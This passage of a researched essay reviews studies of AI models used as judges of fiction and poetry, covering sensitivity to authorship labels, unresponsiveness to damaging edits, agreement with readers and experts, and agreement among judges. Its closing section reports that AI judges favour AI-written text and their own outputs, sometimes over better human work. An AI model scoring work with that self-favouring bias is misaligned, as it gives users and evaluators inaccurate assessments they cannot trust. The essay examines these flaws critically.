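All of this assumes that the author's identity is irrelevant, which critics have long debated. Haverals and Martin cite W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley's essay "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) and Roland Barthes's "The Death of the Author" as famous statements of the view that readers should interpret a text without regard to its author. On this view, a poem has to succeed through its words, whatever the poet intended or had achieved before.

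There is a practical argument for the same policy. An editor usually knows who submitted a story and can decide how much that matters. If an AI judge has already raised the score because of the author's reputation, the editor will count the reputation twice. Unknown writers would also lose the main advantage of an impartial reader.

The opposing view is that a work is more than its words. Haverals and Martin cite research in which readers understood satirical stories better when they knew the author's intention. A speech that praises a dictator extravagantly is flattery if a loyal minister wrote it, but may be a joke at the dictator's expense if a prisoner did. A reader can find the prisoner's version cleverer without misreading it.

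Originality depends even more directly on a work's origin. If a judge praises a story for its fresh plot and then learns that the author copied the plot from an old novel, the judge should lower the originality score even though the text is the same, because the judge was wrong about what the author had contributed. Some readers also value a story partly as one person's account of a life, as the dispute over the Commonwealth prize showed.

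If authorship is part of a work's value, the same text under two names is two different things to judge. A changed verdict is then no longer an error, the f/2 bound doesn't apply, and a judge that never reacted to the author would miss part of the work's value. A reversed label would also give the judge false information about the work, and a judge that reached the wrong verdict by trusting it would have been misled rather than inconsistent.

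An author's name can also be evidence of a work's quality, even if it adds nothing to that quality. Writers who have published ten good novels are more likely than most people to have written another good one, so a hurried judge can guess better by looking at the name. This is sensible if the judge's task is to forecast what readers will think, but it defeats the purpose if the user wanted an independent reading of the text.

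I think these arguments leave the Queneau result mostly intact.

The judges had to say which text matched a style, such as sounding Cockney or avoiding the letter "e", and that depends on the text's words. If they had been giving credit for human originality, their arguments about originality should have changed sides most often, but arguments about rules and vocabulary did so more than twice as often. Two researchers who tested the coding scheme by hand agreed poorly on which explanations were about originality (a kappa of 0.27), which weakens this evidence.

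Researchers can avoid much of the dispute over whether authorship should count by asking for separate scores. Scores for grammar, clarity or continuity of plot shouldn't depend on who wrote the story, though scores for originality or achievement may. If changing the author label changes only the scores for originality or achievement, the result would be hard to call a failure. A change in the scores for grammar, clarity or continuity would be an error on either view.

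### When two wordings ask different questions

Rewording a question raises a similar difficulty, because the new wording may not mean quite the same thing. Elkins and Chun (2026) point out in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* that if people could fairly read two paraphrases differently, different answers to them aren't evidence of failure. So they chose a pair of wordings with an exact logical relation, and asked 16 models about 14 moral dilemmas in the forms "They should do it" and "They should not do it".

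Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "They should do it" and disagreement with "They should not do it" as support for the action. By that count, four small models supported the action 24% of the time with the first wording and 77% with the second. But someone who thinks the action is only permissible can reject both statements without contradiction. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, and had people code a sample of the answers to see whether it mattered. Only 1 of 198 labels recorded an explicit judgment that the action was permissible, so the models' answers weren't based on that distinction. The simple count still overstated real support by 38%, partly because it counted refusals and hedged answers as a yes or a no.

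If a story is mediocre, a judge can consistently answer no to both "Is this story good?" and "Is this story bad?" Asking "Which of these two stories is better?" and "Which is worse?" is a better test of consistency, because a consistent judge must name different stories unless the two are equal.

### Judges that don't react

A judge that gives every story a 7 will pass all of these tests. Chen and colleagues proved that steadiness and responsiveness needn't go together, and measured both in seven AI judges.

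The researchers studied exaggeration in scientific sentences, where a small edit can clearly change the right verdict. For example, if a sentence reports that a method may improve performance in one river basin, changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes it an exaggeration, and so does replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". Other edits, such as a more formal tone or a different order of clauses, should not change the verdict. One model made the edits, a model from another family checked them, and three people independently decided which version, if either, went beyond the evidence. The researchers kept 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't.

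A judge can look steady or responsive depending on how large a change in its score counts as a new verdict. To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked for graded scores and set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits:

| AI judge | Kept its verdict after harmless edits | Changed it after edits that mattered | Gave the same score when asked again |
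|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 44.7% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% | 68% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% | 97% |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% | |

On average, the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that people had agreed were important. They were worst at noticing when a cautious word such as "may" was removed, which changed their verdicts only 21% of the time. Llama 4 Scout reacted to fewer than one in ten of the important changes, though it would look excellent in a study of consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive of the seven judges and the least likely to repeat its exact score. Noise can't explain most of its responsiveness, because harmless edits changed its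 verdict only 8% of the time.

The 31.9% may understate how often the judges responded to exaggeration, because a threshold high enough to screen out noise also screens out some small but real drops in score. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The result shows that steady judges can be unresponsive in practice as well as in theory, but it gives no estimate for fiction, because exaggeration in a scientific sentence is a much narrower quality than the merit of a story.

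A judge can agree with people fairly often while making little use of what a text says, so checking it against human preferences may not reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the human votes in MT-Bench from surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. Given both answers, the programs matched 67.4% of the votes.

### A responsiveness test for stories

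A similar experiment with fiction could start with about a hundred unpublished stories, so that neither the stories nor their reputations are in any model's training data. An editor would make a damaged copy of each one, for instance by replacing the ending with one that ignores the central conflict, or by cutting the scene that makes the ending believable. The editor should add or trim material elsewhere to keep the length the same, because otherwise the judge that counts words would pass.

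Readers then have to confirm the damage, since other people may like an abrupt ending that the editor considers ruined. Ten readers could compare the two versions of each story without knowing which is the original. If they had no real preference, at least eight of the ten would still choose the original about 5% of the time, and at least nine would do so about 1% of the time. Requiring nine will discard more stories, but it leaves few pairs in which readers don't actually prefer the original.

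Edits meant to be harmless need checking too. Chen and colleagues had planned to include sentences padded with extra words, but their first attempts added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. After they removed such phrases, one of the three readers still often thought that describing something more precisely changed what the sentence claimed, so the researchers dropped that type of edit. In a story, almost any rewording might matter to someone. Renaming a minor character or changing the typeface would be safer, if readers confirm they have no preference.

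The AI judge would score each version separately, several times, without being told that other versions exist. Repeated scores of the unedited story show how much the score varies by chance. The test then measures how often damage lowers the score by more than that, and how often a harmless edit moves it by more than that in either direction. A judge that gives the ruined ending a higher score has reacted to the change, but wrongly. Using several degrees of damage, from one contradictory sentence to a missing final scene, would also show how small a flaw the judge can detect.

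Passing would show that a judge notices damage most readers can see, but not that it can choose between two good endings when readers may disagree about which is better.

Researchers could also use the same stories to compare the effect of a label with the effect of damage to the story. They would add a human or an AI label at random to both the intact and the damaged versions. Suppose that removing the final scene lowers a story's score by 0.5 points on average, and that a human label raises it by 0.6 relative to an AI label. The judge would then score a story with a human label and no ending higher than the complete story with an AI label. An editor can understand that comparison more easily than a shift of 34 percentage points, and it doesn't require agreement about what score the complete story deserves.

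## Studies that compare AI judges with readers and experts

Swapping labels or damaging stories can show that an AI judge is inconsistent or unresponsive, but not whether it agrees with people about undamaged work. To test that, researchers have checked AI judgments against the magazine that published a poem, forum votes, readers' ratings and professional writers' answers. AI judges do very well by some of these human standards and badly by others.

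### Poems and the magazines that published them

The best result for an AI judge comes from poetry. In 2015, Carolyn Lamb and colleagues collected 30 poems from *Poetry*, a leading English-language magazine, 30 from smaller magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from a web forum for beginners, where the researchers picked poems that nobody had praised. People without expertise then rated the poems on nine criteria. Their ratings of quality correlated at −0.33 with the prestige of the venue, so they tended to prefer the forum poems. Novelty was the only criterion that correlated positively with prestige, at 0.38.

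In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) gave the same poems to two 2024 models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. In the most successful version, the model received 15 poems at a time, five from each group, and ranked them from best to worst. After 100 such batches, the researchers ranked all 90 poems by average position. Claude's quality ranking correlated with venue at 0.87. This correlation compares the top, middle and bottom thirds of the ranking with the three groups, so at least 74 of the 90 poems landed in the right third.

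The usual comparison, 0.87 against 0.38, is between the model's ratings of quality and the readers' ratings of novelty. For quality, the readers' correlation was −0.33. Chance would rarely produce that result across 90 poems, so the readers seem to have shared a taste that differed from the editors'. For a publisher who wants poems that ordinary readers enjoy, the readers' ratings are the better guide.

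Correlations were much higher when the models judged poems in small batches than when they classified them one at a time, which gave 0.57 for Claude and 0.62 for GPT-4o. The batches also gave each poem about 17 readings, so some of the improvement may come from averaging. Averaging can't explain all of it, though, because Claude also ranked all 90 poems in a single list ten times, and the average of those lists reached only 0.57 for quality.

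The models' answers depended little on the question. When Sawicki and colleagues asked Claude only how clearly each text was a poem, its answers still had a 0.80 correlation with venue. They also asked Claude to rank the poems by how different they were from other poems, and separately by how similar they were. In the reported results, poems from *Poetry* had the highest average position in both rankings and forum poems had the lowest. A poem can't be both the most and the least like other poems, so Claude probably ranked them by a general impression of each one.

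Claude may also have known some of the poems. Poems from *Poetry* are easy to find online under the poet's name, and Claude was asked to list each poem's author and title, so it probably saw both. The consensual assessment technique, which inspired the experiment, hides authors' names. This matters because AI judges often respond to authorship labels. *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (Walsh, Preus and Antoniak, 2024) tested whether models had memorised well over a thousand older poems and searched training data for them. Running the same checks on these 90 poems, and repeating the ranking without names, would show how much recognition affected the ranking.

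Even a judge that had never seen the poems before could succeed by learning what *Poetry* tends to publish. Where a poem appears reflects an editor's choice, which may depend on fashion or the poet's reputation as well as on the poem. Sawicki and colleagues defend using venue as the standard by comparing it to ranking research papers by the conference or journal that published them. But when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, about half of those accepted by one were rejected by the other. Averages over 30 poems are safer than single decisions, and few people would deny that the typical poem in *Poetry* shows more skill than the typical unpraised forum poem. The experiment shows that a model could detect that broad difference, but an editor at *Poetry* has to choose among submissions much closer in quality.

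### Votes on Reddit stories

The test set of *LitBench*, by Fein, Russo and colleagues, has 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one.

Raw votes would have been a poor standard, so the researchers filtered the story pairs. They kept only stories with at least ten votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by at least 25%. The winner was always the later post, so it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. Longer stories had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed more pairs until length didn't predict the winner. A small judge that they trained without this last step mostly preferred the longer story.

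| Judge | Matched the votes |
|---|---|
| Trained judges, no written reasoning | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| Trained judge that reasons before its verdict | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

Random guessing would reach 50%. "Untrained" here means that the model had no special training on votes, though Fein and colleagues did choose a prompt for each model family by testing several on 500 training pairs. In three of the candidate prompts, the task was to predict Reddit votes rather than judge quality.

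Nobody knows how close 78% is to the highest achievable agreement, because no second group of readers voted on the same stories. If a new group would reverse one verdict in five, 78% would be almost perfect. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on the time of posting, social dynamics and the author's reputation. When they read 50 pairs themselves, the winners often had a twist or surprising humour. A forum rewards these merits more than most literary magazines do.

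The best of the trained judges generalised poorly to other material. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. Paid online readers preferred its best pick to its worst 56.4% of the time. That margin is small for the top and bottom of 64 stories, so either the stories were much alike or the judge was finding differences that the readers didn't care about. On five other benchmarks, which consist mostly of edited drafts and AI-written text, the judge scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest. One of these benchmarks is named after *Art or Artifice?*, in which professional writers applied the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. The judge matched 68 of that benchmark's 144 verdicts, about what guessing would give.

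### Ratings from readers

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* used ratings of 200 short stories. A hundred were posts from the same Reddit forum, and five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other hundred. In all, 115 volunteers rated stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, without knowing which ones came from AI. A single AI judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored every story on the same dimensions, also without labels. These are the average scores for five of them:

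| | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The readers' average scores differed significantly on only two of the 11 dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, and were higher for the AI stories on both. The AI judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11. It gave every AI story a 5 on six dimensions, so those scores couldn't show whether any model wrote better stories than another.

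The judge's high scores probably come partly from its prompt. Readers used a scale on which 5 meant "excellent", while the prompt defined a 5 as clear and strong evidence of the quality. A competent story can contain clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. This difference in wording doesn't explain why the human stories got lower scores.

On the human stories alone, the judge's scores varied enough to compare with the readers'. Kendall's tau was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The study calls this a severe misalignment, but the readers' scores were a weak standard because each story had only about 2.2 ratings. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlated at 0.3, even a judge that tracked their shared opinion perfectly would reach a tau of only about 0.5. Compared with that limit, the judge did modestly well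 on elaboration but still failed on surprise.

Translation may also have affected the readers' verdicts by making the human and AI stories seem more alike. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the site offered every story in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read them in Italian read a human plot in an AI model's prose.

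The study's conclusions about AI judges in general are based on Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, with one prompt per dimension. The researchers chose it because others can run it themselves, and noted that commercial models often match human judgments slightly better.

### Professional writers

When Chakrabarty and colleagues devised the Torrance test, they also gave its 14 yes-or-no questions to three language models from 2023. No model's answers correlated positively with the experts'.

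*Decoupled Analysis-Judging* repeated the comparison with four judges from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked directly for scores, the judges reached an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.36 with the experts. Telling them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.26. Showing them human-written stories for reference raised it to 0.58, and a two-step method raised it to 0.71. In that method, one model reads the story and writes notes on each criterion, then a judge scores the notes without seeing the story.

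With direct scoring, kappa was 0.54 for fluency, which includes coherence, but 0.25 for originality and 0.21 for elaboration. Noise in the human answers probably doesn't explain the low kappa for originality, since the experts agreed with each other more about the originality of a story's theme than about the story's coherence.

The improvement from 0.36 to 0.71 is large, but the stories were easy to judge. A quarter came from *The New Yorker* and the rest from 2023 AI models, and the experts rated the two kinds very differently. A judge that only recognised each story's source, and gave it the average total for that source, would correlate at about 0.83 with a single expert's total. Reference stories could help a judge recognise the source by showing it what professional fiction looks like. Researchers would have to report agreement on the *New Yorker* stories alone to show that the two-step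 method detects more than the source, but with only twelve of these stories the result would be imprecise.

### Why the results conflict

| Standard | Source | What the judge did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication venue | Sawicki and colleagues | Ranked 15 poems at a time | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Publication venue | Sawicki and colleagues | Classified single poems | Correlation of 0.57 to 0.62 |
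| Readers' votes | Fein and colleagues | Compared two stories | 73% of pairs |
| Readers' ratings of creativity | *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation* | Scored single stories | Tau of 0.23 |
| Professional writers' answers | *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* | Scored single stories | Weighted kappa of 0.36 |

These statistics aren't interchangeable, but two of them can be put on the same scale. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.23 means that the judge and the readers ordered about 62% of pairs the same way, compared with 73% for the votes. Both figures concern amateur stories from the same forum, and the gap between them is smaller than the original "73%" and "0.23" make it look.

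Asking AI judges to compare works seems to help. A judge that scores stories one at a time can give nearly all of them a 5, as Llama 3.3 did, which doesn't produce a useful ranking. Having to put 15 poems in order forces the judge to distinguish between them. The poems are the clearest evidence that comparison helps, because the works and the standard stayed the same while the task changed.

The range of quality matters at least as much, because the same judge would look much worse on a narrower range. The 90 poems ranged from work in a famous magazine to posts on a beginners' forum, and the Torrance stories ranged from fiction in *The New Yorker* to stories by GPT-3.5. The Reddit stories covered a narrower range. They were all by amateurs, and in the votes test at least ten people had liked even the lower-rated stories.

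Mixing human and AI texts can raise or lower the measured agreement between a judge and people. If people strongly prefer the human texts, as the professional writers did, a judge can increase its agreement just by telling the two kinds apart. If people see little difference and the judge prefers AI text, as in the study with Llama 3.3, mixing lowers agreement. *CLIN* (2026), which compares seven AI judges with human ratings of short Persian literary texts, avoids this problem by reporting results for human and AI texts separately.

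Newer models do better, other things equal. With the same prompt and single poems, the correlation with venue rose from 0.34 for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 0.62 for GPT-4o six months later. But a model's age can't explain why the studies conflict, because Claude 3 Opus had the best result and is older than Llama 3.3. Even the newest judges in the table, such as GPT-5.4, now have successors.

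Finally, human judges sometimes disagree too much to provide a standard for testing AI judges. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three people compared sets of five-sentence stories from two AI systems. On the 14 prompts that all three judged, their agreement (kappa) was 0.72 for creativity but −0.17 for quality. With so few prompts, chance could easily have moved either figure by a few tenths. The researchers understandably dropped quality from the human comparison and relied on automatic measures of it, but this left those measures without a human check.

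### The alternative annotator test

Since people disagree so much, it is unreasonable to expect an AI judge to agree with them perfectly. In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a more realistic standard, the alternative annotator test. An AI judge passes if it matches a group of people at least as well as a member of that group does.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each score the same 100 stories, and so does an AI judge. The procedure first leaves Ana out. For each story, it checks whether the judge's score or Ana's is closer to the scores that Ben and Carla gave, and a tie counts for both. Suppose the judge is at least as close on 62 stories and Ana on 58. A significance test shows whether the judge's share is reliably higher than Ana's share minus a margin, such as 0.1 or 0.2. Calderon and colleagues allow this margin because an AI judge is cheaper than a person. The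 procedure then leaves out Ben, and then Carla. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Testing whether an AI judge can do the job of another human reader is useful to an editor who can't afford one. The test also adjusts for difficulty, because it compares the AI with individual people, who hardly agree with each other on subjects such as abstract art. But it requires several people to score the same works, so it can't use votes that don't identify individual readers, and 2.2 ratings per story are too few.

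*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) allows a rough comparison between Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B and two people who rated unusual uses for everyday objects. The model's ratings correlated with the average of the two people's at 0.57 to 0.64, depending on the scale, while the two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.67 to 0.84. An average contains less noise than one person's ratings, which favoured the model, but its correlations were still lower.

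The alternative annotator test has a serious weakness when people agree poorly, because a judge can then pass it without reading the stories. Think of each person's score as an opinion that everyone shares plus a part peculiar to that person, and suppose nobody is harsher than anyone else. The shared opinion cancels out when we compare Ana with Ben, so the gap between them consists of two personal parts. Now take a judge that gives every story the overall average. The gap between it and Ben consists of the shared opinion, measured from its average, and only one personal part. So:

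average squared gap between two people = 2 × personal variance

average squared gap between the constant judge and a person = shared variance + personal variance

When Ana's and Ben's scores correlate below 0.5, the personal variance is larger than the shared variance, and a judge that gives every work the same score is closer to Ben than Ana is. Scores from single reviewers of research papers correlate at about 0.34, and people's ratings of abstract art at about 0.2. In both cases, this constant judge could pass with enough works, and the margin makes passing easier. Researchers can prevent this by also requiring the judge's scores to correlate with people's, which constant scores can't do.

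### Agreement among AI judges

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers compare AI judges with each other. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with 373 Korean pop songs and 278 music videos by 14 girl groups. Six versions of audio models compared pairs of songs by the same group, and 28 versions of video models did the same for the videos, without sound. Every model judged each pair in both orders, five times per order.

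The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which is 1 when all the judges produce the same ranking. It depends on the number of judges, m:

W = (1 + (m − 1) × average correlation between two judges) / m

The average W was 0.30 for songs, which had six judges, and 0.59 for videos, which had 28. Unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.17 with six judges but only about 0.04 with 28. Converting W to the average correlation between judges gives about 0.16 for songs and 0.57 for videos, so the difference in agreement is larger than the W values suggest. The song and video rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a good song can have a dull video.

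The video models' agreement of 0.57 is less impressive than it would be among 28 independent critics, because the models came from only five families and many were the same model in a different size or with its reasoning switched on. Wang and colleagues also prompted the models to consider choreography, camera work, costumes, sets and "production value". A large budget improves most of these, so the models may partly have agreed about which videos cost more. For three groups, the researchers compared the models' joint ranking with each video's YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations were 0.66, 0.41 and 0.36, and only the highest remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Views reflect popularity and promotion, and no people rated the songs or videos, so the experiment can't show whether the models' rankings reflect good taste.

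In *One Model, Many Modes*, the five judges had an alpha of 0.59 for quality. All five gave the same score to only 6.8% of the texts, though their scores were within one point of each other for 53%. Any two judges put a pair of texts in opposite orders at most 8% of the time, and most of their other disagreements involved ties.

Four of those judges were OpenAI models and the fifth was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On quality, Gemini agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well as the OpenAI models agreed with each other. But when the judges assessed how varied a set of ten responses was, Gemini's weighted kappas with the OpenAI models were 0.24 to 0.30, compared with 0.45 to 0.61 among the OpenAI models. A panel of only OpenAI models would have looked more reliable on variety, without any evidence that it was more accurate. *One Model, Many Modes* warns that agreement among AI judges "measures consistency,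 not correctness".

Language models can agree for several reasons other than being right. Companies train them on much of the same web text, including the same reviews and writing advice. Many models are then trained on ratings from people given similar instructions, or on the outputs of other models. If this training teaches them that vivid description is good writing, five AI judges will praise the same overwritten story. The nine models that Kohli tested made correlated errors even on a language task with a known answer. AI reviewers of research papers also agreed with each other much more than with human reviewers.

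### A preference for AI-written text

AI judges might all overrate prose in the style of AI models. Llama 3.3 favoured stories from models that five other companies had built. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation* calls this self-preference, although Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories it scored. If AI models share a style and judges score it highly, using a judge from a different company does little to prevent this bias.

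One possible cause is that models give predictable text higher scores. Perplexity measures how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict, and AI prose usually has low perplexity. In the same study, the judge's scores on all 11 dimensions fell as perplexity rose, even for novelty, where one would expect less predictable text to score well. But that comparison appears to combine the human and AI stories, so it may only reflect the judge's preference for the AI ones. Among the AI stories alone, the relationship was very weak and in the opposite direction.

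The preference isn't universal. When Haverals and Martin hid the labels, their 13 AI judges split almost evenly between Raymond Queneau's exercises and GPT-4's imitations. Queneau was a professional with a good translator, while the Reddit stories were unedited posts. Llama 3.3 may have been rewarding polish, and it might have scored an edited human story higher. Having a human copy editor edit the stories before scoring would test this.

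Models can also favour text they wrote themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model could recognise its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model may favour its own work even without recognising it, because its training shapes both what it writes and what it approves of. It will probably miss the same flaws when judging that it missed when writing.
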